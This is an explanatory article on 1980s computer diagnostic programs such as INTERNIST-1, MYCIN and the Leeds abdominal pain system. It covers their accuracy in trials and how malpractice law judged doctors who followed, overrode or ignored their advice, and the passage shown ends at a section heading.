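# Doctors' Duty of Care and Computer Diagnosis in the 1980s

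## What did diagnostic programs do in the 1980s, and how did courts judge a doctor's care?

A diagnostic program is software that takes a patient's findings (symptoms, signs on examination, laboratory results) and gives a clinician possible diagnoses or advice. Researchers began work on such programs in the 1960s. By the 1980s the best of them handled hard cases well enough that doctors and lawyers started to ask what would happen in court if a patient was harmed. They asked whether a doctor could be negligent for following a program's wrong answer, for overriding a right one (seeing the advice and deciding against it), or for never using the program.

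Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care the law requires, and malpractice is negligence by a professional in professional work. Most of the writing on these questions came from the United States, where malpractice was already a political dispute. *The Effect of the Information Age on Physicians' Professional Liability* (Kibble-Smith and Hafner, 1986) listed more than two dozen states that had reformed their injury laws by August of that year. Kibble-Smith, a Chicago lawyer, and Hafner, who ran the American Medical Association's library division, thought both sides of the dispute had overlooked the computer.

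### A consultation, step by step

*Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979), a review written for the US Navy, covered 58 programs that had been tested. The Navy wanted help for the corpsmen who serve as the only medical staff aboard submarines. Most of the programs had a store of medical data, a procedure for computing a diagnosis from it, and an interface through which the user typed findings and read results.

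A group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1 during the 1970s and published its scoring in enough detail to work through a case by hand. According to *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982), the program stored profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each profile listed the findings that can occur in the disease, with two numbers beside each finding. The "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding suggests that disease. The "frequency", from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease have the finding. Every finding also had an "import", from 1 to 5, for how important it was to explain the finding in any patient who had it. The team set these numbers by judgment, after reading the literature and consulting expert clinicians, because the literature seldom gave real frequencies.

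The doctor began a consultation by entering the findings that were present in the patient, then those that were absent, using a fixed vocabulary of about 3,550 terms. Miller and colleagues printed a sample case of a woman over 55 with jaundice and fluid in the abdomen, for whom the user entered fifty findings as present and fifteen as absent. The program then listed every disease that could account for any of the findings present and scored each one as follows.

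| Rating | Present, and in the disease's profile (by evoking strength) | In the profile, but absent (by frequency) | Present, but not in the profile (by import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

For alcoholic hepatitis, for example, jaundice has an evoking strength of 1 and adds 4 points. Spider-like blood vessels on the skin have a strength of 2 and add 10. A history of chronic alcoholism has a frequency of 4 in the disease's profile, so if the patient has no such history, the program subtracts 15 and the total falls to −1. Any other finding that alcoholic hepatitis cannot explain lowers the score further.

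A plain ranking would mislead, since patients often have two diseases at once. The program therefore compared the leading disease only with its rivals. A disease counted as a rival if it and the leader together explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. If the leader scored at least 90 points above its nearest rival, the program reported it as the diagnosis, set aside the findings it explained, and started again on the rest. Otherwise, it displayed further questions chosen to tell the competing diseases apart. In the sample case, the first round left two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis, and the next question was about fats in the blood. If useful questions ran out without a clear winner, the program gave the doctor a list in order of score and no conclusion.

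Other diagnostic programs, called expert systems, were built from the recorded knowledge of specialists, often written as if-then rules. Mortimer (1989), in *Computer-Aided Medicine*, gave lawyers a simplified example: if a patient has a running nose, a temperature and sneezing, then the patient has a cold; if the patient has a cold, then prescribe aspirin. MYCIN, the best-known expert system, worked backwards through its rules. It started from the goal of recommending a treatment, searched for rules that could produce a recommendation, and prompted the doctor for the data those rules required.

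The largest group of programs did neither of these things and relied on statistics. About 60% of the studies that Rogers and colleagues reviewed used Bayes's theorem, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(D|S) = P(S|D) × P(D) / P(S)

Here D is a disease and S is what the doctor has found. P(D) is how common the disease is among such patients, P(S|D) is how often patients with the disease show those findings, and P(S) is how often the findings occur whatever the cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that of every 100 people who come to hospital with sudden abdominal pain, 25 have appendicitis and 50 have harmless pain that will pass without treatment, and that a certain kind of tenderness occurs in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Among patients with that tenderness, 20 will have appendicitis for every 10 with harmless pain. This one finding changes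 the odds of appendicitis against harmless pain from 1:2 to 2:1, and the program repeats the step for each item on the form. Programs usually simplified the calculation by treating the findings as independent. Often they are not, and Rogers and colleagues noted work showing that this assumption raised the rate of wrong answers.

### Which programs doctors used

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify blood infections and meningitis and to advise on antibiotics. Doctors never used it routinely, mainly because it was inconvenient, according to Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to many questions, often about laboratory results already stored in another Stanford computer. A consultation could take half an hour or an hour. From late 1978,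 MYCIN was used only for demonstrations and student projects.

INTERNIST-1 also stayed in the laboratory; Miller and colleagues called it a research tool and judged it not yet reliable enough for the clinic. QMR (Quick Medical Reference) reused its disease profiles to let doctors look up diseases and generate lists of possible diagnoses. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, thought such lists were usually too long to narrow a diagnosis much, but useful for checking that the doctor had forgotten nothing. *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease* describes a later version of DXplain, a program from Massachusetts General Hospital that also takes in findings and returns a ranked list of diseases, with a justification for each. QMR and DXplain were both on the market by the time Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested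 them, but that does not show that many doctors used them.

PUFF was used daily to interpret breathing tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues reported in *PUFF* (1983) that it had run since 1979, on about ten patients a day. The hospital version took its measurements from the laboratory's computer, so no doctor had to answer questions. A lung specialist checked each report, corrected it where necessary and signed it.

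In England, the Leeds abdominal pain program came closest to ordinary use at the bedside. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) described a trial at eight hospitals with more than 250 doctors. The doctor filled in a standard form, and the doctor or an assistant typed it into a small computer such as an Apple IIe. The computer then applied Bayes's theorem to the new patient, using the records of 6,000 earlier patients. Doctors got an answer from the computer in about three quarters of the cases where they could have had one.

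The legal debate was well ahead of medical practice. In 1989, Mortimer described INTERNIST and MYCIN as packaged systems that hospitals and physicians use, but the builders' own accounts contradict this. Two years earlier, Schwartz and colleagues had found that few programs, if any, played an active role as consultants to physicians. Most of what lawyers wrote about liability concerned a situation they expected to arise, and they applied existing malpractice law to it.

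### Proving malpractice

An American patient who sued a doctor had to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, that the patient suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. Duty was rarely hard to prove once a doctor had agreed to treat someone. Breach was harder because few jurors know what a reasonable surgeon would do for a patient with a tender abdomen, whereas in a suit over a road accident they can ask themselves what a reasonable person would have done at the wheel.

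Courts judged a doctor against a standard of care, the level of skill and care expected of the profession. They based that standard chiefly on custom, meaning what members of the profession ordinarily did. The patient's side had to call a doctor to testify to what practitioners ordinarily did with such a patient and to explain how the defendant fell short. The defence usually called a doctor who disagreed, and the jury chose between them.

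This gave the profession a large say in setting its own standard, and it left a patient who could find no willing expert with almost no case. Kibble-Smith and Hafner quoted a leading textbook on how reluctant doctors were to testify against each other; in several cities medical and bar associations had begun to set up panels of neutral experts to get round the problem. Custom also mattered for computers in a very direct way. While hardly any doctors consulted a diagnostic program, hardly any expert could swear that an ordinary careful doctor would have done so. (Courts had occasionally found a whole profession's custom too lax, but these were exceptions.)

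### Whose custom? The locality rule

For a long time, American courts judged a doctor's care by the custom of the doctor's own town. In the nineteenth century, they declined to hold country doctors to the standard of city doctors, which became known as the locality rule. An early example is *Small v. Howard*, a Massachusetts decision of 1880. The courts reasoned that a rural doctor might have trained at a poor medical school, and afterwards heard little about new treatments and had no easy way to see them.

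Judges came to dislike the results of the strict locality rule. Patients in a town with poor medical care were entitled only to that poor standard, and in a small town the few doctors who knew the local custom might all refuse to testify. Many courts moved to a "same or similar locality" test, though it was hard to decide which towns were similar. A Minnesota court in 1952 applied the same standard to the Mayo Clinic in Rochester and to doctors in St. Paul. Massachusetts abandoned the strict rule in *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968), where the court measured a general practitioner against the average qualified practitioner, "taking into account the advances of the profession".

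The use of local standards was declining unevenly and had not ended when Kibble-Smith and Hafner surveyed it in 1986. Courts often held specialists, who had national boards and examinations, to a national standard. In many states, they still judged general practitioners only by the practice of similar communities. Oklahoma had enacted a national standard for every physician, while Delaware required by statute that any expert witness know the standards of the local community. Alabama's legislature had enacted a neighbourhood rule, which the state's supreme court then interpreted to mean a national medical neighbourhood.

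Judges repeatedly considered what information a doctor could get. As early as 1916, the Minnesota Supreme Court said that meetings, books, journals and hospital experience "put the country doctor on more equal terms with his city brother". If access to meetings and journals could raise the standard of care the law expected of country doctors, a computer terminal with a telephone line might raise it again.

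### The duty to keep abreast

A doctor also had to keep reasonably up to date with medicine. The locality rule had obscured this duty, which became clearer as the rule weakened. In a 1960s Illinois case about a patient whose broken leg was eventually amputated, the doctor admitted to not having read a book on orthopaedics for ten years.

Kibble-Smith and Hafner used two cases about patients who went blind after drug treatment to show how far the duty extends. In *Reed v. Church* (Virginia, 1940), the court held the doctor negligent because he had the manufacturer's pamphlets, which warned that the drug could cause blindness and described how the trouble begins. In *Mallet v. Pirkey* (Colorado, 1970), the medical literature had reported no serious complications from the drug, and the court would not hold the doctor responsible as a matter of law for its side effects. The cases differed in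 the information available to the doctor at the time of treatment. Kibble-Smith and Hafner concluded that physicians are responsible for information to which they reasonably had access, wherever they practise.

Two decisions from different states, thirty years apart, illustrate the principle but do not make it settled law. They also concern printed warnings, which state a fact about a drug and apply to everyone who takes it. A diagnostic program's output is a computed opinion about one patient, and it does not exist until somebody types in the findings. Neither court faced the harder question of whether such an opinion counts as available information if the doctor could have obtained it by walking to a terminal. Still, lawyers could use the principle because it depended on access to information, which computers were making easier every year.

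### England's Bolam test

English courts never adopted a locality rule. Their test came from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without muscle-relaxing drugs or physical restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he or she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if another body of opinion disagrees. The jury found for the hospital. Under this test, an English doctor who ignored a computer's advice would be fairly safe as long as respectable colleagues would have ignored it too.

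### Arguing without cases

The courts had said almost nothing about diagnostic programs themselves. In 1989 Mortimer wrote that there was still no case or standard for a computer program under the theory of professional liability. Writers argued by analogy instead. Mortimer used an earlier comparison with navigational charts, in which a professional may rely on the accuracy of a chart's data but must still judge what to do with it. She also drew on a New Jersey case in which a dentist's needle broke in a patient's jaw, and on a Texas case about two optometrists who fitted contact lenses badly.

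Such comparisons are imperfect. A navigator with a chart of the rocks still has to choose the course, whereas a ranked list of diagnoses is already a good part of the way to a decision. A program can also put the wrong disease at the top while working exactly as its makers intended, which is harder to notice than a broken needle.

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A twenty-year-old woman comes to an emergency department late in the evening. Her abdomen has hurt since morning, she has no appetite, and she is tender low on the right side, though less so than most people with appendicitis. The doctor on duty suspects the pain will pass and would send her home. The department has a Leeds-type diagnostic program, so the doctor fills in the form, someone types it in, and the program lists appendicitis first.

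The doctor might send her home even though the program favors appendicitis, and her appendix might burst that night. Or the doctor might suspect appendicitis but wrongly defer to a program that gives harmless pain the highest probability. A surgeon who relies on a mistaken printout might remove a healthy appendix. On a busy night, the doctor might not use the computer at all. In each case the doctor owes her a duty, and the damage is clear, whether it is a burst appendix or a needless operation. Surgeons can testify about whether a different decision would have spared her, and about what careful doctors do with a patient who has this history and this tenderness. But in 1985 hardly any American expert could have described from experience what careful doctors do when a computer disagrees with them.

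## How accurate were the programs, and how did doctors respond to their advice?

The doctor holding that printout, and a court, would want to know how often the program was right about such patients and how often doctors were right without it. In law, reasonable reliance means trusting a tool or a colleague as far as a careful doctor would, and it is hard to judge how far that is without some idea of the error rate.

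Diagnostic programs varied widely in accuracy, from 49% to 100% in the studies Rogers and colleagues reviewed. Among programs that used Bayes's theorem, one scored 57% at telling apart asthma, emphysema and two kinds of bronchitis, while another scored 100% at diagnosing gastric ulcers. Rogers and colleagues thought the number and type of diseases probably explained most of the variation between studies. The choice of formula mattered much less, and a researcher who ran ten statistical methods on the same data found a difference of only 13%. Because a program's score depended on the diseases and patients in its test, it was risky to expect the same accuracy from another program, or even from the same program at another hospital.

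### MYCIN among the specialists

MYCIN's builders first tested it on blood infections. The results were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the test was not blinded and the specialists who judged the advice disagreed about the best treatment. In a later test on meningitis, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) mixed the program's recommendations with those of human prescribers so that the evaluators would not know which were the program's.

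A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, making sure to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford had to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism, using a written summary of the history, examination and test results. The eight were five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. They could use any books and take as long as they wanted. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight authorities on meningitis from other institutions then rated all hundred prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that a computer had taken part.

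The raters judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them reached 62.5%. The treatment the patients actually received scored 57.5%, the resident 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN's drugs also covered the treatable organism in all ten cases. The fellow, the resident and two of the faculty specialists each missed one, and the student missed three.

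MYCIN scored highest, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80, but the best specialist was close behind with 50. At least five of the eight raters approved of MYCIN's choices in seven of the ten cases, and the doctors who had treated the patients also won that level of approval in seven. Outside experts therefore rated the program's choices about as highly as those of good specialists, at least on written cases in one narrow field.

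The ratings also show how much experts disagreed. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the eight authorities. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. If a doctor had followed the program's advice and the patient had sued, each side could have found a national authority to testify in its support.

### The INTERNIST-1 figures that lawyers read

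Mortimer wrote in 1989 that INTERNIST had "correctly diagnosed as many cases as most ordinary physicians" in clinical tests. According to a footnote drawn from a magazine article, the program was correct on 25 of the 43 diagnostic problems in 19 cases, while the treating physicians were correct on 28 and clinical experts on 35.

Those totals agree with the original paper by Miller and colleagues, but each of them adds together two kinds of correct answer.

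| | INTERNIST-1 | Treating doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated as definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, but only as first choice on an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Total correct, out of 43 | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program trailed the treating doctors by three diagnoses on the combined count and by six on definite answers alone, but it named slightly fewer diseases that the patients did not have. Mortimer's description is less precise than her numbers. The "ordinary physicians" were clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, and the clinical tests were published teaching cases from 1969, in which an expert reasons through a difficult illness before the pathologist gives the answer. Miller and colleagues typed in the findings that had been available to that expert. They wrote that such cases should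 not be used to validate a program for clinical use.

They had also selected the cases to fit the program. Of 42 cases they looked at, they kept only the 19 in which INTERNIST-1 had a profile for every major diagnosis. This was a reasonable way to test its reasoning, since it could never name a disease for which it had no profile. But they estimated that it covered at most 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75% coverage, if a patient has three major diagnoses, the chance that the program covers all three is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. A doctor cannot tell in advance whether it covers everything a particular patient has.

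INTERNIST-1's most common error, which occurred six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Low potassium helps cause that disturbance, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium. In another case, it could not determine whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and it concluded that a patient with pancreatitis had liver cancer. The program could not explain its reasoning properly, so a doctor who saw only the conclusion would have had little chance of spotting either mistake.

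### Abdominal pain, in Leeds and elsewhere

The Leeds program had its first full trial on real patients in 1971. For eleven months, the surgical unit at Leeds General Infirmary ran it alongside the doctors on 304 people with sudden abdominal pain. The researchers entered the findings of the registrar (a hospital doctor in specialist training) and kept the computer's answer from the treating team. The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each case. The senior doctors often had the advantage of seeing the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer.

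The figures for appendicitis are directly relevant to the young woman in the emergency department. The program correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 patients who had it, and wrongly diagnosed it in six people with harmless pain. The surgeons performed more than twenty needless operations and kept six patients with appendicitis waiting for over eight hours. If they had followed the program, they would have performed six needless operations and delayed none of the necessary ones. These figures would greatly help a patient's lawyer. However, the program could choose among only seven diagnoses. Eight patients needed urgent surgery for conditions it could not name, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, which is a real possibility in a woman of twenty.

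The Leeds group later extended its study to 552 patients and found much the same gap in accuracy between the computer and senior doctors. The doctors also improved during the trial, and the proportion of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, the proportion rose back towards its old level. Taking part had evidently helped the doctors, though not necessarily because of the computer's calculations.

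In a trial at eight hospitals, Adams and colleagues compared 4,075 patients seen before the computers arrived with 12,662 seen afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery fell from 313 a year to 174. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

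In four of the hospitals, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package. Doctors who had only the structured form improved their accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%. Those with forms and computers reached 64.8%, and those who also received reports on their own performance did better still. More than half of the gain from forms and computers together therefore came from the form, which required doctors to ask every question and examine the patient in a set order. Some of the overall improvement also came from doctors writing down a diagnosis more often, since the proportion of patients for whom the first doctor recorded none fell from 14% to 2%.

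This was a before-and-after comparison, and doctors may take more care when they know they are being studied. Adams and colleagues argued that randomising patients would have been impractical and irrelevant, because the trial was meant to change the doctors. They staggered the start in the same four hospitals to allow for the effect of being watched.

The program's own accuracy in the eight hospitals was 68.2%, compared with 91.8% at Leeds. Adams and colleagues thought the lower figure understandable, because registrars had supplied the findings in 1971 and more junior doctors supplied them in the later study. The program applied Bayes's theorem to whatever findings were entered, so if a junior doctor missed tenderness, or recorded it where there was none, the calculation was distorted and the program could not detect the error. Doctors also left out some patients whose diagnosis was obvious,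 and including them raised the figure to just over 70%. An expert witness who told a jury that the program was 92% accurate would have been giving a result from only one surgical unit in 1971.

### Four programs on the market

In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested four commercial programs, DXplain, QMR, Iliad and Meditel, on 105 difficult cases based on real patients. Ten expert clinicians wrote the case summaries. Each program received the findings in its own vocabulary and returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

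The programs' scores for correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, and no program was best on every measure. Only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses they suggested were relevant, and on average the programs included fewer than half of those the experts had considered reasonable. Yet each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant once they saw them.

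A list like that is useful as a reminder but is a poor basis for a decision. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. Physicians can do this only if they already know a good deal about the answer, so those who most need help are the least able to do it.

### Why so few programs reached the ward

Except for the Leeds trials, which took nearly every eligible patient, these tests used cases chosen for their difficulty. Such cases test a program's limits but give little idea of how it would perform in ordinary practice, where most patients have something common and the doctor may need no help. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 also worked from summaries in which someone with medical training had already decided what was worth recording.

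The tests also took no account of time, which mattered a lot on a ward. In the eight-hospital trial, doctors used the computer themselves in only 44.5% of the cases where they could have had an immediate answer. Research assistants ran it in another 29.6%, so a hospital without an assistant could not expect the same level of use. In a survey afterwards, three in ten responding doctors said the system took too much time when they were busy, although nearly all respondents wanted it to be more widely available.

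Most of the tests also did not follow what happened to patients. Yu and colleagues left open the questions of MYCIN's effect on patient care, its cost and its legal implications. Miller and colleagues wanted a trial of accuracy, cost and danger to the patient once they had improved INTERNIST-1. The missing evidence would matter to a patient trying to prove causation in court, because a program's high score on written cases does not prove that consulting it would have changed any patient's outcome.

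In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, a physician and two computer scientists, tried to explain why the promised revolution had not arrived by 1987. They thought the main problem was how the programs reasoned. A programmer writing a rule-based system such as MYCIN had to foresee how every rule would interact with every other, and new rules often disrupted old ones in unexpected ways. Such systems had worked well for finding faults in telephone lines, where a missed fault is easier to tolerate than a misdiagnosis in a seriously ill patient.

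Programs that matched findings to stored profiles, as INTERNIST-1 did, had other weaknesses. They could not follow a disease as it developed, allow for the effects of earlier treatment, or detect when one illness was altering the signs of another. Researchers had begun to build programs that reasoned from causes. Such a program might detect that a patient had lost too little blood to explain the anaemia, and search for a second source of bleeding. But even the fastest computers of the day were too slow to work through every case in such detail.

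Profile-matching programs also could not show the physician how they had reached a conclusion. Schwartz and colleagues thought it "obviously unreasonable" for a physician to rely on a program without such an explanation, and a doctor sued for ignoring such a program could have quoted them to a jury. They doubted that programs would be of great help to physicians much before 2000. In the meantime, they suggested using computers to criticise plans that doctors had already made, which is far easier than making a plan.

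### Did doctors keep their own judgment?

All of this assumes that doctors weigh the program's advice and can reject it. Adams and colleagues worried that doctors might "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose the ability to decide for themselves. They concluded that this had not happened. The few doctors who disliked the system ignored it, and the others appeared to use it responsibly. But this was an impression, because their published results do not count how often doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis after reading the printout.

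Friedman, Elstein and Wolf recruited 216 people at three American universities between 1995 and 1998 for *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (1999). The participants were faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students, in equal numbers. Each person wrote a list of possible diagnoses for each of nine difficult cases, then consulted either QMR or Iliad and wrote the list again.

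Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before consulting the program and 45.4% afterward. The gain was modest because they added the correct diagnosis in 12.0% of cases but dropped it in 6.0%. They dropped it in about 15% of the cases where they had listed it beforehand (117 of 764).

The experiment had no group that took a second look without a program, so some of the changes in both directions may have come from thinking again. Nobody was treating a patient, and dropping a disease from a list is a smaller step than sending someone home. Still, those 117 cases are a harmless version of what lawyers in the 1980s feared, that a program's advice would lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. Students gained more from the programs than faculty and residents did.

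Berner (1999) reported another experiment from the same year in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*. Physicians using a program did better on the cases that the program had handled well in earlier testing, and Berner inferred that it had reminded them of the right disease.

The effect of bad advice is easier to examine with electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity, because computer readings of them became widespread and the computer commonly offers one reading, where QMR offered a long list. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a 2019 systematic review, counts an experiment by Tsai and colleagues (2003) among those in which computer-based interpretation improved accuracy on average. That average combines cases where the computer was right with cases where it was wrong, which *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*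 (2017) separated. When the computer offered a single diagnosis, people read the tracing more accurately if that diagnosis was correct and substantially less accurately if it was wrong. Their confidence was a poor guide to how well they had done, so doctors may not sense when to overrule the computer. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes computer misreadings as common.

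### The same question with far better systems

Current systems are far more capable than any diagnostic program of the 1980s. They accept cases described in ordinary language rather than a fixed vocabulary, and they cover all of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to write answers to questions). Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4. Working alone on complex written cases, it had a median score of 92%, while physicians using conventional reference sources scored 74%. In the 1979 test, MYCIN had led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80.

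Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, so they gained almost none of its advantage. The trial did not measure why, but they may have asked their questions badly or dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impression. If they dismissed correct suggestions, they would resemble the doctor in the 1980s debate who overrides the program, though GPT-4 is much better than the programs of that time.

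Another randomised trial in the same review tested the opposite danger, that faulty advice would mislead physicians. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Some received a language model's unaltered suggestions, while the others received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically serious errors in three of the six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. Those given the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial could not measure how much the training helped, but it showed that the training did not remove the problem.

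Wrong advice can also mislead experienced doctors. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be, so these figures cannot be applied to a real clinic.

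Doctors may be no more easily misled by a computer than by a person. In another experiment, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Schwartz and colleagues had likened a program to a consultant, who owes the treating doctor reasons for an opinion. On this evidence, the comparison was fair, at least for the harm a wrong opinion can do.

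## Why did medical writers say that programs should only advise?

Medical writers in the 1980s generally wanted doctors to use diagnostic programs as they used consultants, whose opinions they were free to reject. The program would offer advice, and a clinician would make the decision and be responsible for it.

Some doctors assumed that programs should only advise, long before there was much medical software. *Social and Legal Problems of Automation in Medicine* (Vallbona, 1965) described a research centre in Houston where a computer calculated how much fluid patients needed and interpreted their breathing tests. Vallbona, a physician there, expected doctors to go on interpreting computer results, because weighing a patient's many signs and symptoms took human sympathy. Vallbona held this view even while reporting that computers had sometimes diagnosed better than experts in a few specialised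 fields, though they were less useful where the signs of different diseases overlapped.

### From oracle to adviser

The builders of INTERNIST-1 first assumed that a program should do more than advise. The first version, finished in 1974, treated the physician as a "passive observer" who typed in the data, according to LIMSWiki's *INTERNIST I*. Two members of the project, Miller and Masarie (1990), later turned against this design. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, they wrote that early developers had been too ambitious, and that the developers' model of diagnostic support was one reason so few doctors had accepted expert systems.

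*Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes QMR, the team's second attempt, as a more interactive program that left the user in control. The change was partly good business, since doctors had shown little interest in a program that simply gave them an answer. It also brought the builders round to a position that Vallbona had held for other reasons 25 years earlier.

### The questions of 1985

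Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), a physician, a philosopher and a lawyer, wrote the best-known early treatment of the ethics, *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*. They asked when it is appropriate to use a medical program, who should use it and how, and what legal status a program has if it gives medical advice. They also asked how anyone could tell that a program was safe, whether communication between programs and users would be clear enough to avoid harming patients, and how to keep records confidential while sharing them among staff. Randolph Miller, the physician, had helped to build INTERNIST-1 and knew its faults well.

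They wrote that "few if any definitive answers are yet available". Twelve years later, Barroso (1997), in *Ethical Problems Generated by the use of Informatics in Medicine*, asked the same questions in almost the same words, found the same lack of answers, and proposed a code of professional ethics to address it.

Miller and colleagues listed physicians, nurses, physicians' assistants, paramedical staff, students, patients, and evaluators working for insurers or the government as possible users. Randolph Miller and two co-authors returned to this list in a textbook chapter, *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics* (Goodman, Cushman and Miller, 2014). They argued that nobody can say who should use a program until they know exactly which clinical question it is meant to answer. They saw little objection to students learning from a program, but were less sure about patients diagnosing themselves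 or administrators using one to judge whether a doctor had acted properly. The 1985 article had raised additional legal concerns about programs sold directly to patients, particularly those that gave advice about one person's case rather than general advice like that in a child-care manual.

By 1979, designers had recognised that what a program needed depended on who would use it. Specialists were the easiest users to build for, because they would recognise an absurd result and know when the program did not apply. A general practitioner would want reasons, especially for advice that went against intuition. A nurse or a patient might act on a foolish suggestion without noticing anything wrong, so a designer would need to add a supervisory program with something like common sense about medicine to protect them.

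By this reasoning, the US Navy's plan for its submarines was among the riskiest, since nobody aboard could judge the program's advice as a critical physician would. But the alternative was a corpsman working without a program. Whether a program is safe enough for such a user depends partly on who would make the diagnosis without it.

De Dombal (1987), the surgeon who led the Leeds work in England, wrote about the ethical problems two years after Miller, Schaffner and Meisel. In *Ethical considerations concerning computers in medicine in the 1980s*, he grouped them under the four usual headings of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and justice. He thought the problems had grown as doctors began to use computers for clinical decisions as well as for records.

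Only some of these headings support the doctor's freedom to decide. A doctor who ignored a program's correct diagnosis of the young woman's appendicitis would fail to do her good, and one who followed a wrong diagnosis would harm her. Justice includes concern for patients in places with no specialist, who stand to gain most from a program but have the fewest people to check it.

Medical writers repeatedly gave four reasons why programs should only advise: a program works only from what someone enters, its knowledge has gaps, the user's input or the program's output may be misinterpreted, and someone must be responsible for the result. Each argument has some merit, but they support rather different conclusions.

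### Working from what someone types in

A doctor at the bedside can see that a young woman is pale and lying very still, or that she hesitates over a question while her mother is in the room. A standard form has boxes for only some of these observations, and INTERNIST-1's fixed vocabulary had the same drawback. Vallbona had already complained that a computer could not determine which data were clinically relevant. Half a century later, Goodman and colleagues still thought people were mostly better than computers at understanding patients, drawing out their history and interpreting the findings.

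This argument supports having a skilled person examine the patient more strongly than it supports letting that person make the final decision. In the 1971 trial at Leeds, the program was right more often than senior doctors who saw the patients in person. For those patients, the program's calculation improved accuracy more than the information missing from the form reduced it.

The program did depend on the quality of the findings it was given, since it did much worse in the eight-hospital trial, where more junior doctors supplied them. But a junior doctor who misses tenderness in the abdomen will also reason badly from that mistake without a computer, so the remedy in either case is a better examination.

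### Gaps in the program's knowledge

The Leeds program and INTERNIST-1 both left out diseases that a patient might well have. A doctor who suspects a bleeding ovarian cyst can act on that suspicion even though no form mentions the condition. Some designers hoped to build programs that would detect cases they weren't built to handle, but a doctor in the 1980s could not rely on a program to do this.

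Programs were incomplete partly by choice. A builder could reasonably make a program for one narrow problem as long as a physician remained responsible for fitting its advice into the rest of the patient's care. Limiting programs to advice protected patients from what the programs left out, and made even incomplete ones worth building.

Doctors also miss diagnoses, and not always the same ones that programs miss. The commercial programs that Berner and colleagues tested all suggested some relevant diagnoses that the experts had missed. This is a reason to consult both, but the doctor should decide between them only if he or she can tell when the program has gone beyond what it covers. Goodman and colleagues held that clinicians should use a program only if they can recognise its errors and, when it is right, understand what its output means. They wanted clinicians to be trained in the software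 as well as in medicine, and to look at the published evaluations of the product as part of that training.

### Misunderstandings between program and user

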